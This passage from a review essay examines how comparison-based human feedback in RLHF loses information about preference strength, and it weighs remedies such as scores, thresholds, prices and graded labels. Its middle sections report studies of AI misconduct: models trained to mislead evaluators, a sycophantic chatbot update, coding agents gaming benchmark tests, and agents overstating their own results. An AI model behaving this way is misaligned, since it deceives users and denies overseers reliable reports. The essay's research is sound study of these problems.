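A stronger policy can also make an old reward model less useful by reducing the spread of its scores. If a reward model mainly separates correct from incorrect arithmetic, a policy that never makes arithmetic mistakes will get nearly the same score for everything. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which two starting policies of equal quality need different reward models. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.

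Knowing both accuracy and spread still isn't enough, because the effect of an error depends on how often the policy writes the misjudged response. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors speed up learning. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response (worth 1) 0.1% of the time, a decent one (0.8) 10% of the time, and otherwise a poor one (−1). In their simplified model of training, the push towards a response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The push towards the decent response is then about 89 times as strong as the push towards the excellent one, so training can get stuck on the decent one for a long time. A reward model that mistakenly scores the decent response as poor avoids this delay.

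Shang and colleagues used this theory to design accuracy measures that ignore errors unlikely to do harm. Across 13 reward models and four policies, these measures usually predicted the improvement in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. However, their correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

### When the policy and the reward model both grow

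In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters and found that, with the size of the reward model fixed, larger policies gained less from training. This could be because the larger policies had less to learn from the reward model, but larger policies also start with higher scores and have less room to improve. Many of the tests were also reasoning tasks with checkable answers, where it matters little that comparisons don't record how strongly one answer is preferred.

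Raychev and colleagues varied the sizes of the judge and the policy separately. They trained policies of different sizes with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With direct judges, the gold rating rose by about 136 points with each doubling of the judge's size and about 176 points with each doubling of the policy's size. On this scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons. Gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. With reasoning judges, the rating rose by 116 points per doubling of the judge and 119 per doubling of the policy, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

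These figures suggest that enlarging either model helps, at least for writing stories that the gold model scores highly. But the two series overlap only where both models have 4 billion parameters, so they can't show what happens when both grow together. Razin et al. and Shang et al. did combine several policies with several reward models, but they chose the reward models for variety rather than scaling them with the policies.

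None of these studies was designed to test whether the gap widens as both models grow. A rising gold rating doesn't show whether it does, because a larger policy might have gained even more from training on the gold reward. Testing this would require training two copies of the policy at each size, one on the proxy and one on the gold reward, and comparing their gold ratings.

### Can scale be enough?

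Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, prove a theorem that supports the view that more data can close the gap. If more comparisons reduce the reward model's uncertainty about every pair of responses to zero, the differences between its scores converge to the true differences in human reward. With a suitable training objective, the policy then converges to ideal human behaviour. This limit is the same however many responses are possible. On this view, the gap is only an estimation error, and the experiments give some reason to expect scale to reduce it, because larger reward models detect flaws and wrong answers better, their scores tend to rest on better reasons, and response length distorts those scores less.

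However, Qiu and colleagues assume a single idealised human reward, and that each judgment is a number equal to the true difference in reward plus random noise, so it already records the strength of a preference. They treat a yes-or-no label as a coarse version of this number and note that their theory applies better to finer scales. Yes-or-no labels can also reveal strength if people's inconsistency follows a known curve, but nobody has established that it does.

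Without that assumption, more data can make a developer more confident in the wrong choice. In the earlier example, two of three users slightly prefer A and the third strongly prefers B, so B is better on average. If many users have these tastes in the same proportions and answer without noise, A wins about two-thirds of the comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them scores A higher. The estimate of A's share of wins is typically off by about 3 percentage points with 300 labels and about 0.03 points with 3 million. A larger reward model would still score A higher, because the smaller one already fits the labels as well as possible.

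A large reward model may still have learned something from pretraining about what is at stake. If A is a restaurant with steps at the entrance and B is accessible, a language model can infer that the choice matters far more to a wheelchair user in the group than to the others. But ordinary reward-model training doesn't encourage the model to use this information. If most labels favour A, a reward model that picks B because of the wheelchair user's needs is marked wrong, and training makes it less likely to do so again. To preserve such judgments, developers would need another kind of supervision, such as scores or reasons that take the stakes into account.

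## How labels and behaviour change as models improve

Comparisons could become less informative as a model improves, even if the labelers are as careful as before. Labelers can easily choose between a good itinerary and one that sends a family to a closed museum, but two good itineraries differ only in small ways, and two labelers may well disagree about which is better.

Meta's researchers saw signs of this while training the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). They collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, with responses in later batches coming from better models. Labelers picked the better of two responses and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Over the 14 batches, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell.

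The researchers attribute the trend to people struggling to choose between two equally good responses. But Meta also asked labelers to move from simple prompts to more complex ones, new labelers kept joining, and the average response grew from 159 tokens to 259. Harder prompts and longer responses could also produce near-ties, so better models may explain only part of the trend.

### What a near-tie is worth

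If two outputs are equally likely to be the better one, a labeler who picks correctly 90% of the time conveys about 0.53 bits per comparison. A labeler who is right 60% of the time conveys about 0.03 bits, roughly 18 times less. Even if labelers with 60% accuracy made independent mistakes, a majority vote would need about 40 of them to be right 90% of the time.

Labellers' mistakes do less harm on near-ties, just as a reward model's mistakes do less harm on similar responses. Suppose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 5. Labellers are then right 90% of the time when the two utilities differ by 0.44, and 60% of the time when they differ by 0.08. A developer who followed one label per pair would lose an average of 0.044 in utility in the first case (0.1 × 0.44) and 0.032 in the second (0.4 × 0.08). Near-ties do little harm in this example, but they make it slow and expensive to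 improve the model further.

Meta's near-tie labels were almost unpredictable. The table shows how often its helpfulness reward model gave the higher score to the response labelers preferred. The last column converts this accuracy into bits of information about the label, assuming that either response was equally likely to win.

| Labeler's verdict | Reward model agreed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 0.29 |
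| Better | 67.5% | 0.09 |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.03 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 0.006 |

A weak reward model could produce the same pattern, but *Llama 2* reports that human labelers also agreed with one another more often when the responses were clearly different. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its next generation of models only on pairs where the preferred response was "better" or "significantly better". This keeps the most informative labels, but if near-ties become more common, developers who follow this rule will discard a growing share of the comparisons they pay for.

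### Why labelers disagree

Labelers may disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ, and asking the same person twice rules out differences in taste between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, had ten participants repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

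If the errors on the two occasions were independent and nobody switched to a tie, those rates would mean that people picked the response they really preferred about 85% of the time when the preference was strong and 71% when it was weak. Each label would then provide about 0.38 bits for strong preferences and 0.13 for weak ones. People seem less consistent about small differences, but with so few comparisons the gap between the two groups could be chance.

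The HelpSteer3 test described earlier is much larger and shows a smaller difference. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a withheld annotator agreed with the others 3.65 percentage points more often when the others had strong preferences than when they had weak ones. The test used only pairs on which the other annotators all chose the same response, which excludes many of the most contested pairs and probably understates the difference.

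Experts don't always agree either. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), five experts ranked AI-written research reports in sets of three, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set. When the researchers split these rankings into pairs, two experts agreed on only 55.0% of them. Treating ties more leniently raised the figure to 82.9%, so much of the disagreement was about whether the two reports were tied.

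Agreement was substantially higher when the researchers looked only at three systems of clearly different quality. This is better evidence for the near-tie effect than Meta's trend, because the prompts did not get harder over time. But some of the disagreement arose because the experts valued different things. One mostly preferred relevant, complete reports, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported a report's claims. More careful experts would still disagree about these priorities, and a single policy would still have to serve people on both sides.

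Experts in aesthetics agreed more when they compared outputs than when they scored them one at a time, according to *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026). The experts' individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and one expert gave the highest or lowest score 81% of the time, while another did so 10% of the time. The share of comparisons that each expert called a tie ranged from zero to about a quarter. Experts who called more ties agreed less with the group, which suggests that some near-ties contain differences that other people can see.

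### AI judges and their own work

AI judges agree with one another more often than people do. In *TaP* (2025), human labelers agreed on nearly 80% of 300 randomly selected comparisons, and AI labelers agreed on more than 90%. This agreement is useful only if the judges are right for different reasons. For example, ten judges that all favour the longer response, whatever it contains, provide no more information than one.

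*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* also tested an AI judge by scoring each report and converting the scores into comparisons. The judge matched the experts' verdicts on 51.6% of pairs, nearly as often as the experts matched one another. In a smaller test, it agreed with 65.0% of verdicts from experts working near their own field, but only 57.3% from experts judging answers to their own questions on topics they knew intimately. These samples of 60 and 75 pairs are too small to establish a difference, but the direction is a little worrying because developers would most want an AI judge to imitate deep experts as models take on harder work.

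An AI judge may also favour its own writing. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* tested this on news summaries, using comparisons and scores from one to five. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries significantly better than two weaker models recognised theirs. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a newer study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

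The effect of a model's preference for its own style depends on which outputs developers compare. If the model judges two of its own responses, the preference should mostly cancel out. If it compares its response with one from a person or another model, the label may reflect who wrote each response rather than which is better.

### Errors that evaluators miss

A near-tie is harmless when the two outputs are about equally good, but it can be very harmful when one contains a serious error that nobody notices. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes such errors harder to notice.

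They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Wen and colleagues used three different rewards:

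| Reward used in training | Kind of feedback | Approval by evaluators | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reward model trained on people's judgments of answers | Ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passing two simple tests of a program | Automatic test | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

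The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the second row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than right. Their accuracy on the programs fell from 68.7% to 54.3%. If they were equally likely to misjudge working and broken programs, and half of the programs worked, the information a verdict gave about whether a program worked fell from about 0.10 bits to about 0.005 bits.

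Evaluators made more mistakes on programs written after training even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540), so less effort doesn't explain the result, at least here. Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for actual correctness. These models answered correctly more often, and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The flaws in the other rewards therefore seem to have caused the extra mistakes.

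Only the first row of the table involves comparisons, and the effect there is about as large as with ratings. Comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer an answer, but that probably didn't cause the effect, since the basic problem was that people could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment compared models before and after training, not smaller models with larger ones, and its evaluators were under time pressure. It shows that training can make labels less reliable, but it doesn't measure whether having more behavioural options makes this worse.

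More capable models still make errors that a hurried reader could miss. In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Staff at the research group Epoch AI caught the mistake while grading the work against a rubric. Someone who compared two polished write-ups without checking the experiments might well have preferred the flawed one.

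Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could match a training technique that human researchers had developed. The best attempts achieved 15% of its performance gain. They answer the title's question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Measuring the gain directly reveals the shortfall, but a labeler who sees only the agent's summary has no measurement to check it against.

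### Can AI help people judge AI?

AI can help people judge difficult outputs. An assistant can criticise an answer, suggest test cases or break a task into smaller parts, and two models can debate the answer in front of a judge. Wen and colleagues list these approaches, but add that most studies had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which evaluators need the most help with.

AI criticism can now be very good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of journal articles with well-paid human experts' reviews, which editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct.

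Other comparisons of human and AI reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the journal BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another study, two editors of a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which an AI had written, and gave the AI reviews higher ratings on five of seven criteria. All these studies assess the reviews themselves. They give some reason to expect that an AI assistant could help labelers notice errors, but they don't measure how many more comparisons the labelers would get right.

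### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot model GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each click rates a single response rather than comparing responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new reward, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

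Comparisons played a part in the decision to release the model. OpenAI first tried it with a small number of users and looked at their clicks, usage and choices in side-by-side comparisons. These results and most of the automated evaluations were positive. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

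The episode shows that ordinary users can give favourable feedback on a change that the developer, on reflection, considers harmful. Recording how strongly users preferred the new model would not obviously have helped. If people enjoy flattery, a more precise measure of their enjoyment is still a measure of the wrong objective. The episode does not show that greater capability widens the gap between feedback and the true objective, since OpenAI changed several things at once in an existing model.

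OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the same update, mentions that a single default personality could not suit all the preferences of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. This difficulty is closer to the one in the theorems.

### Reward hacking across model generations

Reward hacking means raising a measured score by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the task well. A model with more behavioural options could have more ways to do this. The studies that compare models of different ability mostly use automatic scores, so they show how capability affects behaviour under a flawed reward, but not whether comparative feedback causes the flaw.

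*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the source of the traffic experiment described earlier, tested nine hand-written rewards in four simulated environments. In some cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold, so the drop was hard to predict from the results of weaker agents.

One kind of flaw in those rewards is called misweighting. The reward covers the right goals but gets their relative importance wrong, for example by giving too little weight to a city's carbon emissions compared with its commuting times. A reward model trained on comparisons that don't record how strongly people prefer each option could make the same mistake if many people slightly prefer a shorter commute and a few suffer badly from the pollution.

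There are more direct measurements for recent programming models. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 attempts at benchmark tasks, each of which had passed an automatic check or another kind of grader. AI judges counted an attempt as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the test to gain credit. Two human reviewers checked 39 attempts and agreed with each other on 31, and the AI judges matched them on all 31.

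The table gives the share of passed tasks with a violation on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rise in the middle column fits the worry about larger repertoires. Among tasks that both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, only the newer model committed a violation in 70, and only the older model did in one. For Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, the numbers were 25 and one. Where only the newer model committed a violation, it could probably have passed without one, since the older model had passed with no confirmed violation. The newer models seem to have exploited flaws that the older models had not found or used.

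The fall in the last column is strong evidence that the trend is not inevitable. Part of the fall could be an artefact, because a model that stops exploiting a test may fail the task and drop out of the count. But when Luo and colleagues looked only at the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5's rate was 67%, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1. They don't attribute the improvement to better alignment, since the testing conditions also differed between models.

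Rates also depend heavily on the test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, another benchmark, the violation rate fell from 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 1.5% for Fable 5 to 3.0% for Fable 5.1, apparently a difference of one task. Luo and colleagues also cite the evaluator METR, which found reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted flaws and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

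Capability and reward hacking don't always rise together. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks with no exploits, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% with an exploit rate of 0.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) contrasts this with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same reinforcement learning. That difference suggests that training affects exploit rates, and the review warns against inferring a general effect of scale from differences between models.

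*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave eight recent programming models 20 tasks, with three attempts at each. It concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. Across all eight models, attempts to cheat tended to be more common on tasks at the edge of what the models could solve. If that pattern holds, a more capable model should exploit fewer of today's tasks, although developers will also give it harder ones. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol don't fit the pattern neatly, since it exploited dozens of tasks that a weaker model had already passed without a confirmed violation.

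## Collecting information about the strength of preferences

Developers can go beyond simple comparisons by asking people how much better one response is than another, or they can change what the answers are used to decide. The main remedies address different causes of the gap between what comparisons reveal and the true objective.

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, thresholds and prices | Missing preference strength | Differences in how people use a scale; overoptimisation |
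| Graded labels and ties | Part of the missing strength; too few comparisons | Differences beyond the top grade |
| Separate policies for groups | One choice serving many contexts | Missing strength within each group |
| Fresh comparisons | Too few comparisons; overoptimisation | Missing strength |
| Automatic checks and rubrics | Missing strength, where success is measurable | Anything the check or rubric doesn't cover |

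### The case against scores

The obvious way to measure the strength of a preference is to ask for a score, but developers have reasons to avoid this. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) list the usual ones in *The Benefits of Diversity*: people use rating scales inconsistently, context affects their ratings, and the best items bunch together at the top of the scale. Most of the published findings they review favour comparisons, and they know of only one paper that argues the opposite. A labeler's standards may also rise as models improve, so a response that scored 5 last year gets 4 today. Comparing old responses with new ones avoids that problem.

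Scores are also hard to compare between people. If one user rates A at 5 and B at 1, and another rates A at 3 and B at 4, A wins on average by 4 to 2.5. But the second user may avoid extreme ratings, in which case a one-point gap could mean as much to them as a four-point gap does to the first user. Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same spread would make these two users cancel out. It would also erase a real difference if the second user cares less, and we can't tell from the ratings which is true.

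Evidence on reliability favours comparisons only slightly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to rate the helpfulness of two responses on a five-point scale, then mark one as slightly better, better or much better. The annotators' agreement on preferences was only 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Keeping only the three most similar annotations for each pair, and dropping pairs where even these differed widely, raised it to 0.84. Dropping near-ties as well raised it to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. The lead for comparisons therefore depends on filtering that removed much of the disagreement.

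The ratings missed some fine distinctions. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. But overall, the difference between two ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference, so the two methods measured much the same thing.

Ratings and comparisons can also be combined. Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, which puts both on one scale. In their simulations, a mixture did better than either alone for the same labelling budget when the order of the top items mattered most. Cheap ratings can identify the leading candidates, and comparisons can then rank them.

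### A few scores for each voter

Scores don't have to be complete or precise to prevent the worst losses. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, assume that every voter has already ranked all m options, and study how much a few questions about value can add. Their guarantees are for deterministic rules:

| Value questions per voter | Distortion |
|---|---|
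| None | order m² |
| 1 | order m |
| order log m | order √m |
| order log² m | constant |

The first row needs the unit-sum assumption, but the others don't. The method for the last row uses binary search. With 100 options, a simplified version works like this:

1. Ask for the value of the voter's top option.
2. Find the lowest-ranked option worth at least half as much. Because the ranking is known, this takes at most 7 questions.
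3. Repeat the search for a quarter, an eighth and so on down to 1/128. The total is at most 50 questions.
4. Round each option's value down to the nearest of these levels, and count anything below the last level as zero. Pick the option with the highest total.

Rounding loses at most a factor of 2. Each value counted as zero is less than 1/128 of the voter's top value, while the winner's total is at least 1/100 of all the voters' top values combined. The distortion is therefore at most 2 + 100/128, or about 2.8. With 10,000 options, a hundred times as many, the same method needs only about four times as many questions (at most 197 per voter) and has a distortion of at most 2.6.

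The answers can also be rough. If each is within a constant factor of the truth, the distortion is still constant, though larger. This answers part of the case against scores, but a five-point scale wouldn't be enough because it can't show that one option is worth a hundred times as much as another.

The number of questions can't fall much further. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) prove in *Beyond the worst case* that constant distortion requires at least on the order of log m questions per voter. They also show that rankings can fail on average, not only in the worst case. In their example, each voter values each option at 1 with a tiny probability and otherwise at 0, so on average the whole electorate contains only one case of a voter valuing an option. The rankings don't reveal which voter this is, and no rule based on them does much better than picking an option at random. For such all-or-nothing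 values, one question per voter is enough to bring the average distortion down to a constant.

#### When the voters are prompts

Zhao and colleagues cite the log² m result as a promising way around their own theorem, but they don't mention that it gives the number of scores per voter. In their model, each prompt is a voter. With a million prompts and 100 strategies, the method above could take 50 million scores, plus a complete ranking of the strategies for every prompt. Scoring every strategy on every prompt would take 100 million scores and no rankings. In this example, the method saves at most half of the scoring, so it is much more than a small supplement to existing comparisons.

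Sampling prompts can make it practical to collect this information. The method of Amanatidis and colleagues has to question every voter because any one of them might have enormous stakes. If every utility lies between 0 and 1, no single prompt can matter that much. By a standard statistical bound, scoring 100 strategies on about 1,700 random prompts is enough to estimate every strategy's average utility to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. That takes 170,000 scores, however many prompts there are. The developer would need a sample of this size for each group of prompts that the model treats alike.

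*Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election* (2025) makes a similar distinction between questions per voter and total questions. It uses distances instead of utilities, and the voters elect a committee. A modest total number of questions, spread across the voters, is enough for constant distortion.

### Asking whether a response is good enough

A threshold question asks only whether an option is worth at least a certain amount. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, have every voter sort all m options using the same t thresholds, without ranking them. Each voter's utilities add up to 1. The best possible distortion for choosing a single option is then of order m^(1/(t+1)) for randomised rules and m^(1/t) for deterministic ones. For 10,000 options, this gives:

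| Thresholds (t) | m^(1/(t+1)) | Guarantee, randomised rule | Guarantee, deterministic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 43 | 283 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 54 |

With three thresholds, the randomised rule can use 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. It credits each option with the lower end of its band, and options below 0.001 get nothing. Half the time it picks the option with the most credit, and otherwise it picks at random. For values above 0.001, the credit is at least a tenth of the true value. For values below 0.001, the uncredited value is less than ten times the 0.0001 per voter that a random option is worth on average. Picking by credit therefore limits the first error to a factor of 10, and picking at random does the same for the second. Because the rule uses each method only half the time, the overall limit is a factor of 20.

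Asking voters whether they value each option above a single threshold already gives a worst-case loss of order √m for m options, the same order that a complete ranking allows. With 10,000 options, each voter gives 10,000 yes-or-no answers, whereas a complete ranking contains about 118,000 bits. What a labeler is asked can therefore affect worst-case loss more than how many bits the answer contains.

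With a fixed number of thresholds, the loss still grows with the number of options, m. Keeping it constant requires on the order of log m thresholds. People may also struggle to decide whether a response provides a thousandth of the total utility of everything the model could write.

Varying the threshold between people makes the task much easier. Amanatidis and colleagues describe a method from 2018 that gives each voter one threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Someone who values a response at 0.3 has a 30% chance of approving of it, because 30% of thresholds are at or below 0.3. The share of people who approve is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average utility, and the distortion approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Each answer is one bit, like a comparison, but carries cardinal information. The method depends on people sharing an absolute scale and using it accurately,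 which critics of ratings doubt.

### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum try to use money as a common scale. They start from the impossibility result mentioned earlier, which has a short proof. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers can agree on the better response to each prompt and still prefer different models, because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that uses only comparisons picks the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they don't prefer.

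They doubt that choice frequencies can show how strong preferences are. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The frequencies are about the same, although the stakes are very different.

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. An improvement worth $5 should count for as much as five improvements worth $1, even on different prompts. Training then fits the difference in reward between the two responses to this amount. If the data cover every prompt and response, and the amounts are accurate, training finds the model the developer prefers among those it can reach.

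Five labelers provided more than 25,000 judgments, and said that naming an amount made each one take roughly 6–10% longer. Whitfill and Slocum compared ordinary DPO with a version that used the amounts:

- In 401 small cases, the models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which whole model they preferred. The version with amounts favoured the right model 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for DPO.
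- In a simulation, a gold reward model supplied either the exact reward difference or only its sign. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the differences gave an average gold reward about 50% higher.
- With the human labels, both methods preferred the right response in about 51% of held-out pairs, barely better than chance. Weighting the pairs by price gave 56.7% for the version with amounts and 52.8% for DPO.
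- On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%.

The version with amounts did better on substantive differences (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on style (55.6% against 66.7%). This is the trade-off one would hope for, but both versions scored poorly on substance.

The simulation comes close to the experiment missing from the research on overoptimisation, because it kept the responses and the gold reward the same while varying how detailed the labels were. However, the two methods also used different loss functions, the formulas that training minimises, so some of the improvement may come from the new formula rather than the extra information. The simulation also didn't vary the number of strategies, so it can't show whether preference strength becomes more valuable as a model gains options.

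The labelers didn't have to pay the amounts they named, and may not have been willing to. The amounts also don't show how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Whitfill and Slocum aim to serve a single developer's preferences, and they put the labelers on a common scale by dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. Applied to a population of users, this method would treat everyone as caring equally strongly overall. Leaving the amounts unadjusted would give more weight to people with more money.

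### Graded labels and ties

Many datasets already contain rough information about the strength of preferences. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out that people often find it easier to call a preference strong or weak than to give it a number.

Even letting labelers declare ties can help. In the earlier example with three queries, strategy A was worth 1, 1 and 0, while C was worth 0.9 on every query. Ordinary comparisons favour A by two to one. If labelers declare a tie whenever the gap is below 0.2, the first two comparisons become ties and C wins the third, so C correctly comes out ahead. If C were worth only 0.1 on every query, A would win the first two and tie the third, so A would correctly come out ahead. However, the threshold has to suit the task, and ties hide small improvements that might add up.

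Grades can also represent the share of people who would prefer a response. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer it. They prove that finer labels reduce the error from limited data, provided the labels are right on average. In their experiments, finer labels made reward models more accurate, as did including some ties.

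That definition measures how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. If 70% of readers slightly prefer a short answer and 30% badly need a longer one, the ideal label is 0.70 in favour of the short answer. Liu and colleagues also prove that finer labels lead to the same result as yes-or-no labels when data is unlimited. Their method reduces the number of labels needed, but it doesn't measure the strength of preferences.

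Weighting each pair by its grade does use the strength of preferences. Wang and colleagues count a "much better" label three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. In the earlier example, cutting a sentence improves 70% of answers by 0.1 and makes 30% worse by 0.5. The weighted vote is 70 for cutting and 90 against, which is correct because cutting lowers the average. But if the cut harms only 20% of answers, the vote becomes 80 to 60 in favour, although cutting still lowers the average. The vote is wrong because each harm is five times as large as each improvement but counts only three times as much.

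Wang and colleagues compared several ways of using their labels by the resulting accuracy on the original RewardBench:

| Training data and method | Score |
|---|---|
| Preferences without strength | 91.5 |
| Strength sets a minimum gap between scores | 91.5 |
| Strength sets the weight of each pair | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings alone | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

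The two kinds of feedback seem to complement each other, and how a developer uses information about preference strength matters as much as having it. But the differences are small, and RewardBench doesn't test trade-offs between prompts, where preference strength should matter most. When Wang and colleagues trained policies with DPO, using preference strength made no clear difference on Arena-Hard. The three versions scored between 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of nearly 3 points.

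*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises such methods for adding strength to the Bradley-Terry formula without modelling how people choose a grade. It instead uses ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories that doesn't need to assume equal steps between them. *GOPO* (2026) argues that reward models trained on comparisons often get the size of a difference wrong even when they get its direction right, so it trains the policy only on the ranking of responses. This avoids relying on a misleading scale but can't restore information about which prompts matter most.

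Labeling instructions also affect how informative a grade is. In *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026) let voters mark strong preferences in a ranking, again using distances instead of utilities. If marking is voluntary, the worst-case distortion of the best deterministic rule stays at 3, the same as for plain rankings, because voters might leave out every mark. If voters must mark every strong preference, a missing mark is also informative, and lower distortion is possible.

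The benefit of knowing how strong preferences are can shrink as options are added. If a preference counts as strong when one option is at most half as far from the voter as the next, Abbaszadeh and colleagues' lower bound for deterministic rules is 2.00 with two options, 2.88 with ten and 2.996 with twenty. Their rule does much better than 3 when every voter's first strong preference comes near the top of the ranking, which they think is common in real elections.

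### Separate policies for groups

If a model has information about its users, it can respond differently to different users. Brodkey and colleagues divide users into groups that the model can recognise, for example from account settings. The groups can overlap, so a parent who works from home may belong to two. Their method keeps a policy for each group and blends the policies of all the groups a user belongs to. After each comparison, it adjusts these policies and how much each contributes to the blend.

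With enough data, every group gets the distortion guarantee that Nash learning provides for the whole population, measured against the best single policy for that group. As before, the guarantee is better when people mostly agree, which is more likely within a well-chosen group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. If that group has 1% of users, the method therefore needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total as it would for the whole population.

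The coffee experiment used ratings from 3,369 people and six overlapping groups, including groups based on age, gender and coffee expertise. Each person contributed one simulated comparison. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group and results from a second study, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing different personas.

| Method | Coffee | Answers |
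|---|---|---|
| Group-specific policies | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing uniformly at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, Nash learning raised average utility across the population but left the worst-served group worse off than a random choice would have, which the average alone would not have shown. The simulated labels contained no noise, a case for which the theory gives no guarantee. The two trained methods ranked in the same order at β = 4 (1.09 against 1.27 for the coffees).

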